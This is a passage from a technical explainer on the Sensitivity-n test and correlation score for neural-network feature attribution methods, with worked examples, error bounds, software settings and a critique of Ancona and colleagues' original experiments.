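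Gradient × Input also requires x·h_i′(x) = h_i(x). Away from zero, the derivative of h_i(x)/x is then (x·h_i′(x) − h_i(x))/x² = 0, so the ratio is constant on each side of zero. Each h_i is therefore a straight line through the origin for positive x and another, possibly with a different slope, for negative x. The closest true version of the "only if" half is that if Gradient × Input satisfies Sensitivity-n for all n at every input, the model is linear except for a possible kink at the baseline.

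A model can also be additive at one input but not at others. The four-feature model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃x₄ is not additive at (1, 1, 1, 1). At (1, 1, 1, 0), the product x₃x₄ is already zero, so removing feature 3 or 4 changes nothing, and the attributions (1, 2, 0, 0) satisfy all 15 equations.

Additivity at a single input, however, guarantees success only for Occlusion-1. It constrains the outputs at the input itself and at the versions with features removed, but Integrated Gradients uses slopes in between. The last model in this table has interactions that vanish whenever x₁ is 0 or 1:

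| Model and input | Occlusion-1 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂ at (2, 3) | (4, 3), passes | (4, 3), passes | (8, 3), fails |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) at (2, 3) | (2, 3), passes | (2, 3), passes | (2, 3), passes |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ at (1, 1) | (1, 1), passes | (5/6, 7/6), fails | (0, 1), fails |

In the last row, removing either feature lowers the output from 2 to 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. A test that only removes features can't detect the interaction, but the interaction still affects the attributions of Integrated Gradients.

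### A model with no interacting pair

To prove the "only if" half, Ancona and colleagues claim that a model that is not linear must have two features i and j for which

$$d(\{i, j\}) \neq d(\{i\}) + d(\{j\})$$

Sensitivity-1 would fix the attributions at d({i}) and d({j}), and Sensitivity-2 would require them to add up to d({i, j}), so no method could satisfy both if d({i, j}) ≠ d({i}) + d({j}). This reasoning is sound, but the inequality does not follow from nonlinearity, as the additive models above show, or from a failure of additivity.

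Consider the model

$$S = 1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)(1 - x_3)$$

at the input (1, 1, 1). The output is 1 as long as at least one feature is 1, because one of the factors is then zero. Removing one feature changes nothing, and neither does removing two. Removing all three lowers the output to 0. Every single effect is 0 and every pair effect is 0, so every pair passes the test, although the model is far from additive.

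The saturating network from the first section also behaves this way when it has a third input, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). Occlusion-1, Gradient × Input and ε-LRP give (0, 0, 0), which satisfies Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 but misses the entire output at n = 3. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which satisfies only Sensitivity-3. With N inputs, attributions of zero satisfy Sensitivity-n at every size from 1 to N − 1, even though they explain none of the output.

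The proof must use a larger set in place of the pair. Suppose the model is not additive at the input x, and let T, of size m, be a smallest set whose removal effect differs from the sum of the single effects. Sensitivity-1 requires R_i = d({i}) for every feature, so the attributions in T do not add up to d(T), and no attribution satisfies both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-m. In the example m is 3, but the published proof assumes that m is always 2.

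An interacting pair can also be found by changing the input. Let i and j be any two features in T, let U be the rest of T, and let the new input y be x with U removed. Because T is a smallest failing set, every smaller set inside it is additive, so removing i from y still lowers the output by d({i}), and removing j lowers it by d({j}). Removing both lowers it by d(T) − d(U), which is not d({i}) + d({j}). In the example, y is (1, 1, 0). The output at y is 1. It stays at 1 when either of the first two features is removed and falls to 0 when both are removed.

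If a model is not additive everywhere, the pair exists at some input y, though not necessarily at the input being explained. This y may be an input that does not occur in the task, such as a photograph with a region blanked out. A model could therefore be additive for every pair of pixels in every natural photograph and still not be additive for larger sets of pixels.

### The size of the unavoidable error

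When a model is not additive, any attribution that gives one number per feature will have some error. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes each method's attributions as weighted sums of independent effects, which involve one feature, and interaction effects, which involve several. Some methods assign part of an interaction effect to a feature that isn't involved in it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the Shapley value conceptually limited for non-additive models, even when the features are independent.

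The attributions alone do not reveal the error. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). Both models have Shapley values of (1, 1, 1), but these values satisfy all seven Sensitivity-n equations for the sum and only three for the model with the product. To tell such cases apart, Kumar and colleagues compute a residual for each feature. They first record how much the output changes when the feature joins each possible set of the others. They then find the closest changes that could result from assigning one value to each coalition. The residual is the difference between the recorded changes and these closest ones. The residuals of all features are zero exactly when the game is inessential. In the model with the product, the residual is zero for the first feature and non-zero for the other two.

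Han and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error of linear explanations, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error over all inputs is at least that of the best linear function, where "best" means having the smallest largest error. The bound follows directly from this definition. The theorem doesn't show where the large errors occur, though, and for removal tests it would be useful to know which subsets cause them.

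You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, study exactly this for products of features. They define the deletion error of a set T as

$$\left| d(T) - \sum_{i \in T} R_i \right|$$

which is the amount by which the attributions miss one Sensitivity-n equation. Their model is the product x₁x₂⋯x_N with every feature equal to 1. Removing any non-empty set lowers the output from 1 to 0. For each N from 2 to 20, they used linear programming to find the attributions with the smallest total deletion error, and then fitted a curve to the results. The smallest total is approximately e^(0.664N − 1.159), which is about 183,700 for 20 features. They conclude that attributions incur at least exponentially large error. A later version of the paper presents the growth beyond 20 features as a conjecture.

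This error is summed over all 2^N subsets, and 2^N = e^(0.693N) grows faster than the fitted curve. For N = 20, dividing by the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets gives an average error of about 0.18 per subset, for removal effects of size 1.

One can also calculate the minimum exactly. The total error is a convex function of the attributions and does not change if features swap places. Averaging a solution over all reorderings of the features therefore cannot make it worse, so some best solution gives every feature the same attribution a. The total is then

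$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \binom{N}{k} |1 - ka|$$

For even N, this is smallest at a = 2/N, where sets of fewer than half the features get too little credit, sets of exactly half get the right amount, and larger sets get too much. The sum at that point is

$$\binom{N}{N/2} - 1$$

or 184,755 for 20 features, close to the fitted value. For large N, the binomial coefficient is approximately 2^N · √(2/(πN)). The total does grow exponentially for every N, as You and colleagues conjectured, though the growth rate approaches 0.693 and not the fitted 0.664. The average error per subset shrinks, from 0.25 for 10 features to 0.18 for 20 and 0.03 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

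Errors at particular subset sizes can be large even when the average is small. With 20 features, the best attributions are 1/10 each, which satisfy Sensitivity-10 exactly. They predict a fall of 0.1 when one feature is removed and 2 when all 20 are removed, but the output falls by 1 in both cases. The average error is low only because most subsets of 20 features contain about ten of them. If each size from 1 to 20 counts equally instead, the best possible average error is 0.40, with attributions of 1/14. As N grows, that average approaches √2 − 1, or about 0.41. How severe the unavoidable error looks therefore depends on the weight given to each subset size, which is a reason to report results separately for each n.

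The error also depends on whether the test adds or removes features. You et al. define an insertion error, which compares the gain in output from adding a set of features to a blank input with the sum of their attributions. For the product, the output doesn't change until the last feature is added, so attributions of zero are wrong for only one set, and the total error is at most 1. The model 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) behaves the opposite way, with a total deletion error of 1 for attributions of zero, so exponential deletion error is a property of products rather than of interactions in general.

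To obtain exponential insertion error too, You and colleagues split the features into three equal groups, A, B and C, and add the product of the features in A and B to the product of those in B and C. For up to 20 features, they fit the smallest total insertion error with e^(0.198N + 1.332) + 4.778, where N is the number of features. This curve is only a rough trend, not a strict lower bound. With 18 features it gives about 139, but setting every attribution to zero gives a total error of 128, because each product equals 1 for only 2⁶ = 64 of the possible sets. Averaged over all 262,144 sets, that error is less than 0.0005.

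You et al. respond to these errors by assigning scores to possibly overlapping groups of features. In a deletion test, a group's score is lost when any of its features is removed. The product needs only one group, containing every feature, with a score of 1. The four-feature model needs three groups, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, with scores 1, 2 and 3. These scores reproduce all 15 removal effects, including the effect of removing the pair {3, 4}, where single-feature attributions failed.

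You et al. prove that a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features needs at most m groups for exact group scores. But m can be large. For example, multiplying out 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) gives seven terms, one for each non-empty set of its three features. The group scores from these terms are exact, but there are as many of them as there are removal effects to explain.

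## The correlation score

Few models are additive, so almost every attribution method fails some of the equations for a given n. A pass-or-fail test would not distinguish small errors from large ones, so Ancona and colleagues measure how closely the summed attributions follow the removal effects. The Sensitivity-n score is the Pearson correlation between the two over random sets of n features.

### From random sets to a curve

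Suppose we remove k sets from one input, each with n features. For the j-th set, write A_j for the sum of its attributions and d_j for its removal effect, with Ā and d̄ for the averages over all k sets. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (A_j - \bar{A})(d_j - \bar{d})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (A_j - \bar{A})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (d_j - \bar{d})^2}}$$

The numerator is positive when sets with above-average attribution also tend to have above-average removal effects. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the k points (A_j, d_j) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 if they lie on a falling one. The full procedure is:

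1. Take an input x, compute its attributions and record S_c(x).
2. Fix n and draw k sets of n features uniformly at random.
3. For each set, add up the attributions, then run the model with the set at its baseline to get d(T).
4. Compute the correlation between the k sums and the k removal effects.
5. Repeat for other inputs and average the correlations.
6. Repeat for other values of n, which gives a curve of score against n.

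Ancona and colleagues varied n from one to about 80% of the features, drew 100 sets of n features at each size, and averaged over about a thousand inputs from each dataset. They chose the sets uniformly because they assumed no prior knowledge of how the features are correlated. Uniform sampling also makes the test usable for any kind of input.

Later papers modify this procedure. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which proposes an attribution method based on information bottlenecks, also spaces the set sizes logarithmically, but it mostly removes 8 × 8 pixel tiles instead of single pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses 200 sets per size on 1,000 photographs. Because film reviews differ in length, it removes a fixed percentage of their words instead of a fixed number. This is harmless because each correlation involves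 only one review, so all its sets still have the same size.

The removal effects do not depend on the attributions, so a comparison can use the same model runs for every method. Using the same sets is also fairer, because no method can then be tested on easier sets by chance. With 100 sets per size, ten sizes and 1,000 inputs, step 3 still requires a million model runs.

### The four-feature model again

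The model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1) has so few sets that no sampling is necessary. These are its six pairs, with the sums for Occlusion-1, whose attributions are (1, 2, 3, 3), and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions are (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5):

| Set T | d(T) | Occlusion-1 sum | Integrated Gradients sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| {1,4} | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
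| {2,3} | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| {2,4} | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| {3,4} | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

In the order of the table, the removal effects deviate from their average by −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and −1, and the squares of these deviations add up to 4. The Occlusion-1 sums deviate by −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with squares that add up to 5.5. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives 1.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, so

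$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4 \times 5.5}} \approx 0.21$$

For Integrated Gradients the deviations are 0, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their squares add up to 1 and the products also add up to 1, so r = 1/√(4 × 1) = 0.50.

The same calculation for the other sizes, with the attributions (2, 3, 1, 1) that solve the equations for n = 3 as a third candidate, gives:

| Attributions | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
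| Occlusion-1: (1, 2, 3, 3) | 1.00 | 0.21 | −0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients: (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Solution for n = 3: (2, 3, 1, 1) | −0.64 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Occlusion-1 satisfies five of the six equations for pairs but scores 0.21, while Integrated Gradients satisfies two and scores 0.50. Occlusion-1 makes only one error, but it greatly lowers the correlation because {3,4}, a pair with one of the lowest removal effects, gets the highest sum of all. Integrated Gradients gives sums that are 1.5 too low for four pairs, which lowers the correlation less. The mean squared gap between sum and effect, the kind of loss that infidelity uses, is 1.5 for both methods. So even when every pair is included, the ranking of the two methods depends on whether one counts exact matches, squares the errors or computes a correlation.

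The score is negative at n = 3 because Occlusion-1 ranks features 3 and 4 highest, yet neither produces any output alone on a blank input. Each set of three leaves one feature in place, and the sum over the set is larger when that feature's attribution is smaller. For any N, the score at n = N − 1 equals the correlation between the attributions and the outputs that the features produce alone on a blank input.

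Sensitivity-n computes a separate correlation for each set size because larger sets have larger attribution sums and usually larger removal effects, and a correlation pooled across sizes would mostly reflect this. Pooling all 15 non-empty sets would give Occlusion-1 a score of 0.80, although its average over the three sizes is only 0.19. Identical attributions for all four features would score 0.83 on the pooled correlation, even though they contain no information about the features.

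### Settings in two software packages

Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the score. So does attribench, a library that implements the metrics from *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Their documented settings differ from each other and partly from the original settings.

| Setting | Ancona and colleagues | Quantus defaults | attribench |
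|---|---|---|---|
| Sets per size | 100 | no such argument | user must choose |
| Sizes | 1 to about 80% of features | up to 80%, in steps of one feature | user must choose smallest, largest and number of steps |
| Baseline | zero | "black" | user must supply one or more |
| Change to attributions | none described | normalises by the maximum | no option |
| Output | target output | softmax probability | user must choose |

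Quantus has no argument for the number of sets per size. Its documentation describes uniform sampling over the features, but anyone comparing its scores with published ones should first check in the source code how it forms the sets. By default, the set size increases by one feature at a time, which takes many model runs on large inputs. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 627 set sizes up to 80% of its pixels, and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 40,140. At 100 sets per size, the photograph would need about four million model runs.

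A black baseline can differ from a zero baseline. In the handwritten digits used by Ancona and colleagues, zero was mid-grey and the background was black, so replacing a background pixel with black would have no effect. Quantus also offers white, mean and random replacement, and attribench offers constant values, blurring, random values and averages. Random replacement makes d(T) vary from run to run, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero for every method.

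Normalising an input's attributions by dividing them all by one positive number does not change r, because it divides every sum by the same number. Normalisation could change r if a program computed a single correlation over the sums from several inputs, because each input would have its own divisor.

Taking absolute values, which Quantus leaves off by default, can change the score. The additive model 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) has the attributions (3, −2, 1), which score 1 whether one feature or two are removed. Their absolute values, (3, 2, 1), score 0.40 in both cases. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* prints a warning for Faithfulness Correlation, a related metric, that normalising or taking absolute values may destroy or skew information in the explanation. For a correlation within one input, the warning about absolute values is the serious one. The generic usage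 example in the Sensitivity-n class documentation still turns absolute values on.

The choice of output can also affect the score. "Restricting the Flow" and "Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain" use logits, the raw class scores of a network. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Removing a feature that supports only a rival class therefore raises the target class's probability even if the target's logit stays the same, so attributions computed for a logit should be tested on that logit.

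With only two classes, the mismatch can be mild. Suppose the logit is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and a sigmoid turns the logit into a probability. The attributions (1, 2, 3) score exactly 1 on the logit, whether one or two features are removed. On the probability, they score 0.97 for one feature and 0.98 for two.

Some descriptions leave the sign of the score unclear. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in artificial settings, correlates the predicted probability after each removal with the summed attributions and treats a greater correlation as better. The attribench documentation also describes correlating the model output with the sums. Taken literally, this reverses the score. Because S_c(x) is constant for one input, using the output after removal instead of the removal effect turns r into −r, so perfect attributions would score −1. Both descriptions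 probably omit the subtraction, which "Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain" includes in its formula, but anyone who codes the test from the prose should include it.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Multiply every attribution by a positive number α and add a constant β to each. The sum over a set T becomes

$$\sum_{i \in T} (\alpha R_i + \beta) = \alpha \sum_{i \in T} R_i + n\beta$$

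Adding a constant β to every attribution adds nβ to the sum for every set of n features, so the correlation does not change. In the four-feature model, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5), but (101, 102, 101.5, 101.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) would get the same scores. The last of these adds up to 0 instead of 6 and makes the first feature appear to lower the output.

A high score is therefore no evidence that attributions have the right size or even the right sign. The score depends only on the differences between attributions, up to a common factor. This makes it a much weaker test than sensitivity-n itself, which fixes the scale.

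Requiring correlation instead of equality has practical uses. "Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain" averages each pixel's attributions over the three colour channels, while Ancona and colleagues add them, and the resulting factor of three does not change the correlation. The score can also rank methods whose attributions were never meant to add up to a change in output, such as Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image.

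The score can still show when a local attribution is being used as a global one. In the earlier investment model, the investment with the larger slope has the smaller removal effect, so the slopes score −1.

Suppose a method scores exactly 1 over all the sets of size n. The removal effects then lie on a rising line, d(T) = αΣR_i + γ, so the corrected attributions αR_i + γ/n satisfy Sensitivity-n. A perfect score thus means that the attributions would satisfy the property after some rescaling and shifting. The correction may change with n, however, and this is how a model with interactions can produce perfect scores at every size. Consider

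$$S = \sum_i a_i x_i + c\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

with every x_i equal to 1. The sum inside the brackets is N before removal and N − n after, so

$$d(T) = \sum_{i \in T} a_i + c\,(2Nn - n^2)$$

The last term depends only on the number of features in T, so it is constant when that number is fixed. The attributions a_i therefore score 1 at every n from 1 to N − 1, as long as they are not all equal. But the model is not additive, because removing two features together lowers the output by 2c less than the sum of their separate effects.

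With N = 4, c = 1 and a = (1, 2, 3, 4), three of the methods disagree about every feature and still have perfect scores:

| Method | Attributions | Score at n = 1, 2, 3 | Sum for {1,2}, where d = 15 | Sum for all four, where d = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | (8, 9, 10, 11) | 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 38 |
| Integrated Gradients | (5, 6, 7, 8) | 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 26 |
| Gradient × Input | (9, 10, 11, 12) | 1, 1, 1 | 19 | 42 |

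None of the three is correct for the pair, and two overstate the total by more than 40%. The attributions would have to be (7, 8, 9, 10) to satisfy the equations for pairs.

### When there is no score

A correlation needs variation on both sides. If all the sums or all the removal effects are equal, the formula gives 0/0.

At n = N there is only one set of features to remove, so the correlation is undefined and the score cannot test completeness. One run of the model on the baseline input is enough to check completeness directly. "AttributionLab" describes a curve that runs from n = 1 to 224 × 224, the total number of pixels, but the correlation is undefined at the last point.

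If all attributions are equal, the score is undefined at every n. The score can also be undefined because of the model. For the product x₁x₂⋯x_N at all ones, every removal effect is 1, so the score is undefined for any attributions, including the equal attributions of 1/n that satisfy Sensitivity-n. The score is also undefined for the saturating network with three inputs, because removing one or two features has no effect and there is only one set of three features.

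Real networks rarely produce exact ties, but a confident classifier can come close. If removing a few pixels barely changes the probability of the correct class, the removal effects may differ by little more than rounding error, and the program will still correlate the attributions with those differences. Inputs with exact ties have no score, so the program has to either drop them or substitute a value, and the choice affects the average. If a tenth of the inputs have no score and the others average 0.50, the overall average is 0.50 when those inputs are dropped and 0.45 when they are counted as zero.

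### The highest possible score

A low score may result from a poor attribution method, or the model's features may interact so strongly that no attribution could score higher. Calculating the best possible score for a given input and set size n distinguishes the two cases. The derivation below does not come from a published source, but it uses only averages over all sets of size n and the definition of the score.

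For each feature i, compare the sets that contain it with those that do not:

$$D_i = \text{mean of } d(T) \text{ over sets with } i \;-\; \text{mean of } d(T) \text{ over sets without } i$$

Feature i belongs to a fraction p = n/N of the sets. Counting how often features occur alone and together gives the covariance between sums and effects, and the variance of the sums:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = p(1-p)\sum_i R_i D_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)\,\frac{N}{N-1}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

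where R̄ is the average attribution. The D_i add up to zero, because every set has the same number of features. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations then splits the score into two factors:

$$r = C_n \cdot \mathrm{corr}(R, D), \qquad C_n = \sqrt{\frac{n(N-n)(N-1)}{N^3} \cdot \frac{\sum_i D_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}}$$

The factor corr(R, D) is the ordinary correlation between the attributions and the D_i across the N features. It is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the attributions match the D_i up to a positive scaling and a constant shift. C_n does not depend on the attribution method, so it is the highest score any method can reach for this model, input, baseline and subset size. Its square is the share of the variance in d(T) that one number per feature can account for.

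For pairs in the four-feature model, the three sets with feature 1 have removal effects of 3, 4 and 4, and the three without it have 5, 5 and 3. The averages are 11/3 and 13/3, so D₁ = −2/3. The same comparison gives D₂ = 2/3 and D₃ = D₄ = 0. With Var(d) = 4/6, the ceiling is

$$C_2 = \sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3}{64} \cdot \frac{8/9}{2/3}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}} = 0.50$$

No attribution can score above 0.50 on pairs here, so at least three quarters of the variance remains unexplained. Integrated Gradients reaches this maximum because its attributions, (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5), are a rescaled and shifted version of D. A score of 0.50 would look mediocre in a published curve, although it is the best possible here. Occlusion-1's attributions correlate with D at 0.43, so it scores half of that, 0.21.

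At n = 1 and n = N − 1 the equations always have a solution, so the ceiling is 1 whenever the score exists. But reaching it takes a different set of attributions at each of these sizes. In the four-feature model, no single set can average more than 0.45 over the three sizes. Integrated Gradients reaches this limit too, though it may not do so for other models.

Estimating a ceiling for a real network takes many runs, because it requires many more sets than features, and then fresh sets to test the result. An image of 784 pixels has 784 attributions to adjust, which is generally more than enough to fit the removal effects of 100 sets perfectly, even if the effects are pure noise.

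Some attribution methods, such as LIME, already do something close to this. As "Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain" describes it, LIME removes random subsets of features, runs the model on the results and fits a sparse linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original input. If it used only subsets of size n, weighted them equally and did not enforce sparsity, the fitted coefficients would maximise the Sensitivity-n score at that size. Such a method has an advantage in the test because it fits the same kind of data that the test uses. Occlusion-1 has a similar advantage at n = 1.

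### How much 100 sets can tell

With k random sets, the sampling error of a correlation is roughly

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1 - \rho^2}{\sqrt{k-1}}$$

where ρ is the score over all possible sets. This approximation assumes that the sums and effects follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. For k = 100 the error is about 0.10 when ρ is near zero, 0.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.9. A score of 0.15 for one image is thus hard to distinguish from no relationship at all. Using 200 sets lowers the error near zero only to 0.07.

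Averaging over inputs helps much more. Independent errors of 0.1 shrink to 0.1/√1000 ≈ 0.003 over 1,000 inputs. "Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain" uses 256 images per dataset, which shrinks them to about 0.006. These figures cover only the error from drawing random feature sets. Scores also vary between images. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, the average over 1,000 images estimates the average for all such images with a total error of about 0.007. Comparing two methods on the same images removes some of this error, because an image that is difficult for one method is often difficult for the other.

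The error formula contains k and ρ but not the number of possible subsets, just as the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. That paper also argues that the approximation gets exponentially worse as images grow, because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially, but this is wrong as a general statement about sampling. However, large images can have much lower scores, which makes the same error large relative to the score.

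The formula fails when a few features have very large effects and the sets are small. Suppose one pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph determines the output and the others do nothing. At n = 1, a sample of 100 sets misses this pixel 99.8% of the time. When that happens, all the removal effects are zero and the score is undefined. Even if each set contains 1% of the pixels, about 500, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 sets includes the pixel. Averaging over 1,000 photographs cannot correct for this if most of the samples miss the pixels that matter.

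## The original experiments

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared attribution methods by removing features in order of attribution and tracking the output. They removed one feature at a time, or 100 at a time for the largest network. They reported this experiment in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of the paper that introduced Sensitivity-n. For the final version, they computed Sensitivity-n scores on the same twelve networks.

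| Data | Network | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MLP, two hidden layers of 512 units; four versions | 784 pixels | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST digits | CNN, two convolutional layers; four versions | 784 pixels | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | CNN, four convolutional layers | 1,024 pixels | 80.5% |
| 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs | Inception V3, already trained | about 89,000 pixels | 95.9% |
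| IMDB film reviews | MLP, one hidden layer of 250 units | up to 500 words | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM with 64 units | up to 500 words | 87.3% |

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, and a CNN is a convolutional network. The four versions of each MNIST network use different nonlinearities: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (an S-shaped curve through the origin) and softplus (a smoothed ReLU, ln(1 + e^z)).

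The experiments used the procedure described in the previous section for every network. The largest sets contained about 80% of the features, so only 157 pixels of a handwritten digit kept their values. Ancona and colleagues published the scores as curves, without a table of values, so the results mostly show the shapes of the curves and large gaps between them. Small differences between methods are hard to judge, particularly because the paper reports only one trained network per version.

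### Small sets and large sets

Occlusion-1 scores 1 at n = 1 by construction, and its score falls steadily as n grows in all the experiments. The left end of each plot is easy to interpret because any other method's score at n = 1 is the correlation between its attributions and those of Occlusion-1.

The decline in correlation means that the effects of single features predict joint effects less well as the sets grow. On the simple models, though, the correlation stayed rather high even for medium-sized sets of pixels.

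Ancona and colleagues' main advice, based on these curves, is to use Occlusion-1 to find the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP to capture nonlinear effects of many features together. Speed also matters, since Occlusion-1 needs about 89,000 runs of Inception V3 to explain one photograph, while DeepLIFT needs one forward and one backward pass, plus a run on the baseline.

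The test supports the first half of the advice less well than it seems to. It draws its sets at random, and a random set of five pixels from a digit has only about a 3% chance of containing any of the five most important ones, and about a one in 2.4 trillion chance of containing all five. A high score at small n is therefore almost no evidence about what happens when the top few features are removed together. The removal-order plot from the first section does address this, and Occlusion-1 does better in it at first, but it covers a single image.

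The second half is also an empirical claim. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, but that doesn't guarantee any particular score for smaller subsets of features. In the four-feature model from the earlier sections, it scored only 0.43 at n = 3. A method can also "capture" interactions without identifying them. In that model, Integrated Gradients gave 1.5 to each of the two interacting features, just as it would for two independent features worth 1.5 each.

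Which method is better depends on n, and averaging each curve over all values of n hides this. *AttributionLab* nevertheless ranks methods by such an average, in an experiment where the curves of several methods crossed repeatedly.

### Methods that resemble each other

On some networks, including the MNIST MLP with tanh units, Gradient × Input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did. Ancona and colleagues take this to mean that the slope at the input is close to the average slope that Occlusion-1 uses.

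A single tanh unit with 100 inputs, all equal to 1 and all with weight 0.02, shows why this is plausible. The weighted sum of its inputs, z, is 2. Removing one input lowers z only to 1.98, and the slope of tanh hardly changes between those values. Occlusion-1 therefore gives each input 0.00144, close to the 0.00141 from Gradient × Input. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs at once, which takes z from 0 to 2 through the steep part of the curve, and gives each input 0.00964, nearly seven times as much. With hundreds of pixels, removing one rarely changes a unit's z much, so Occlusion-1 and Gradient × Input should often agree.

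Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had nearly the same scores on every network except the LSTM. Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT is a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, it isn't even an approximation. Along the straight line from baseline to input, each hidden unit's z_j changes at a constant rate, so its average slope is

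$$\int_0^1 f'\big(\bar{z}_j + \alpha (z_j - \bar{z}_j)\big)\, d\alpha = \frac{f(z_j) - f(\bar{z}_j)}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}$$

The right side is DeepLIFT's substitute slope, so the two methods give identical attributions. This applies to the film-review MLP if the attributions explain the output before any final sigmoid. In deeper networks, units beyond the first hidden layer do not generally change at a constant rate, and the chain rule does not hold for average slopes. The methods' agreement on the MNIST networks and Inception V3 is therefore more informative than their agreement on the MLP.

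Even there, similar curves are weaker evidence of a good approximation than similar attributions would be. Two methods can give every feature a different attribution and still have identical scores, as the previous section showed. Correlating the two sets of attributions directly would show how good the approximation is, without any extra model runs.

The LSTM is the expected exception, because its gates multiply activations. Ancona and colleagues advise against using the method on such networks. The documentation of *DeepExplain*, Marco Ancona's software library for these methods, repeats the warning and extends it to GRUs, another kind of gated recurrent network.

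### The film-review classifier

On the film-review MLP, all the methods coincided and scored near the maximum for almost all n. This is why Ancona and colleagues call the network nearly linear.

Both the network's architecture and the results support this. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, so its output is exactly linear in the word vectors as long as no unit switches on or off. Occlusion-1 removes only one word at a time, yet its attributions track the effects of removing most of the review. Gradient × Input also does well, although it fails on curved functions even when they are additive.

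But a high score alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Several methods score exactly 1 on the model in the previous section, even though all its features interact. That model was artificially symmetric. A more realistic problem is that removing random sets of features weakens the effect of interactions between particular words on the score.

Suppose a review has 500 words, of which 450 each shift the output by 1, half of them up and half down. The other 50 form 25 pairs like "not good". In each pair, "good" alone adds 1, "not" alone adds nothing, and the two together subtract 1. So for a tenth of the words, the effect depends on whether another word is present. If we remove random sets of 250 words, the highest possible score is still about 0.97. Integrated Gradients reaches that score and Occlusion-1 gets about 0.94, so both would look close to perfect on a plot.

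The interactions can be detected from the sums. Occlusion-1 assigns −1 to "good" and −2 to "not", although removing both changes the output by only 1. Over the whole review, its attributions add up to −75, while the removal effect is −25. A matching total would not prove additivity, since errors can cancel, but comparing sums with removal effects for feature sets of several sizes would give much stronger evidence than the correlation does.

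Padding may also have made the task easier. Ancona and colleagues limited reviews to 500 words and padded the shorter ones. If the test counted padding as removable features, a method could get part of its score on a short review by distinguishing words from padding.

### ε-LRP and the wrong kind of slope

ε-LRP gave the clearest failure. It matched Gradient × Input on networks with only ReLUs, as it must, and failed on those with sigmoid or softplus units. This is also the best-controlled of the comparisons, because the MNIST networks share their data and layers, and the versions of each differ in accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A poorly trained model can't explain the difference.

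Ancona and colleagues trace the failure to the ratio f(z)/z, which ε-LRP uses in place of the slope. Its behaviour near zero depends on whether the nonlinearity passes through the origin:

| Nonlinearity | f(z)/z at z = −0.01 | f(z)/z at z = 0.01 | Slope at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | −50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | −69 | 70 | 0.50 |

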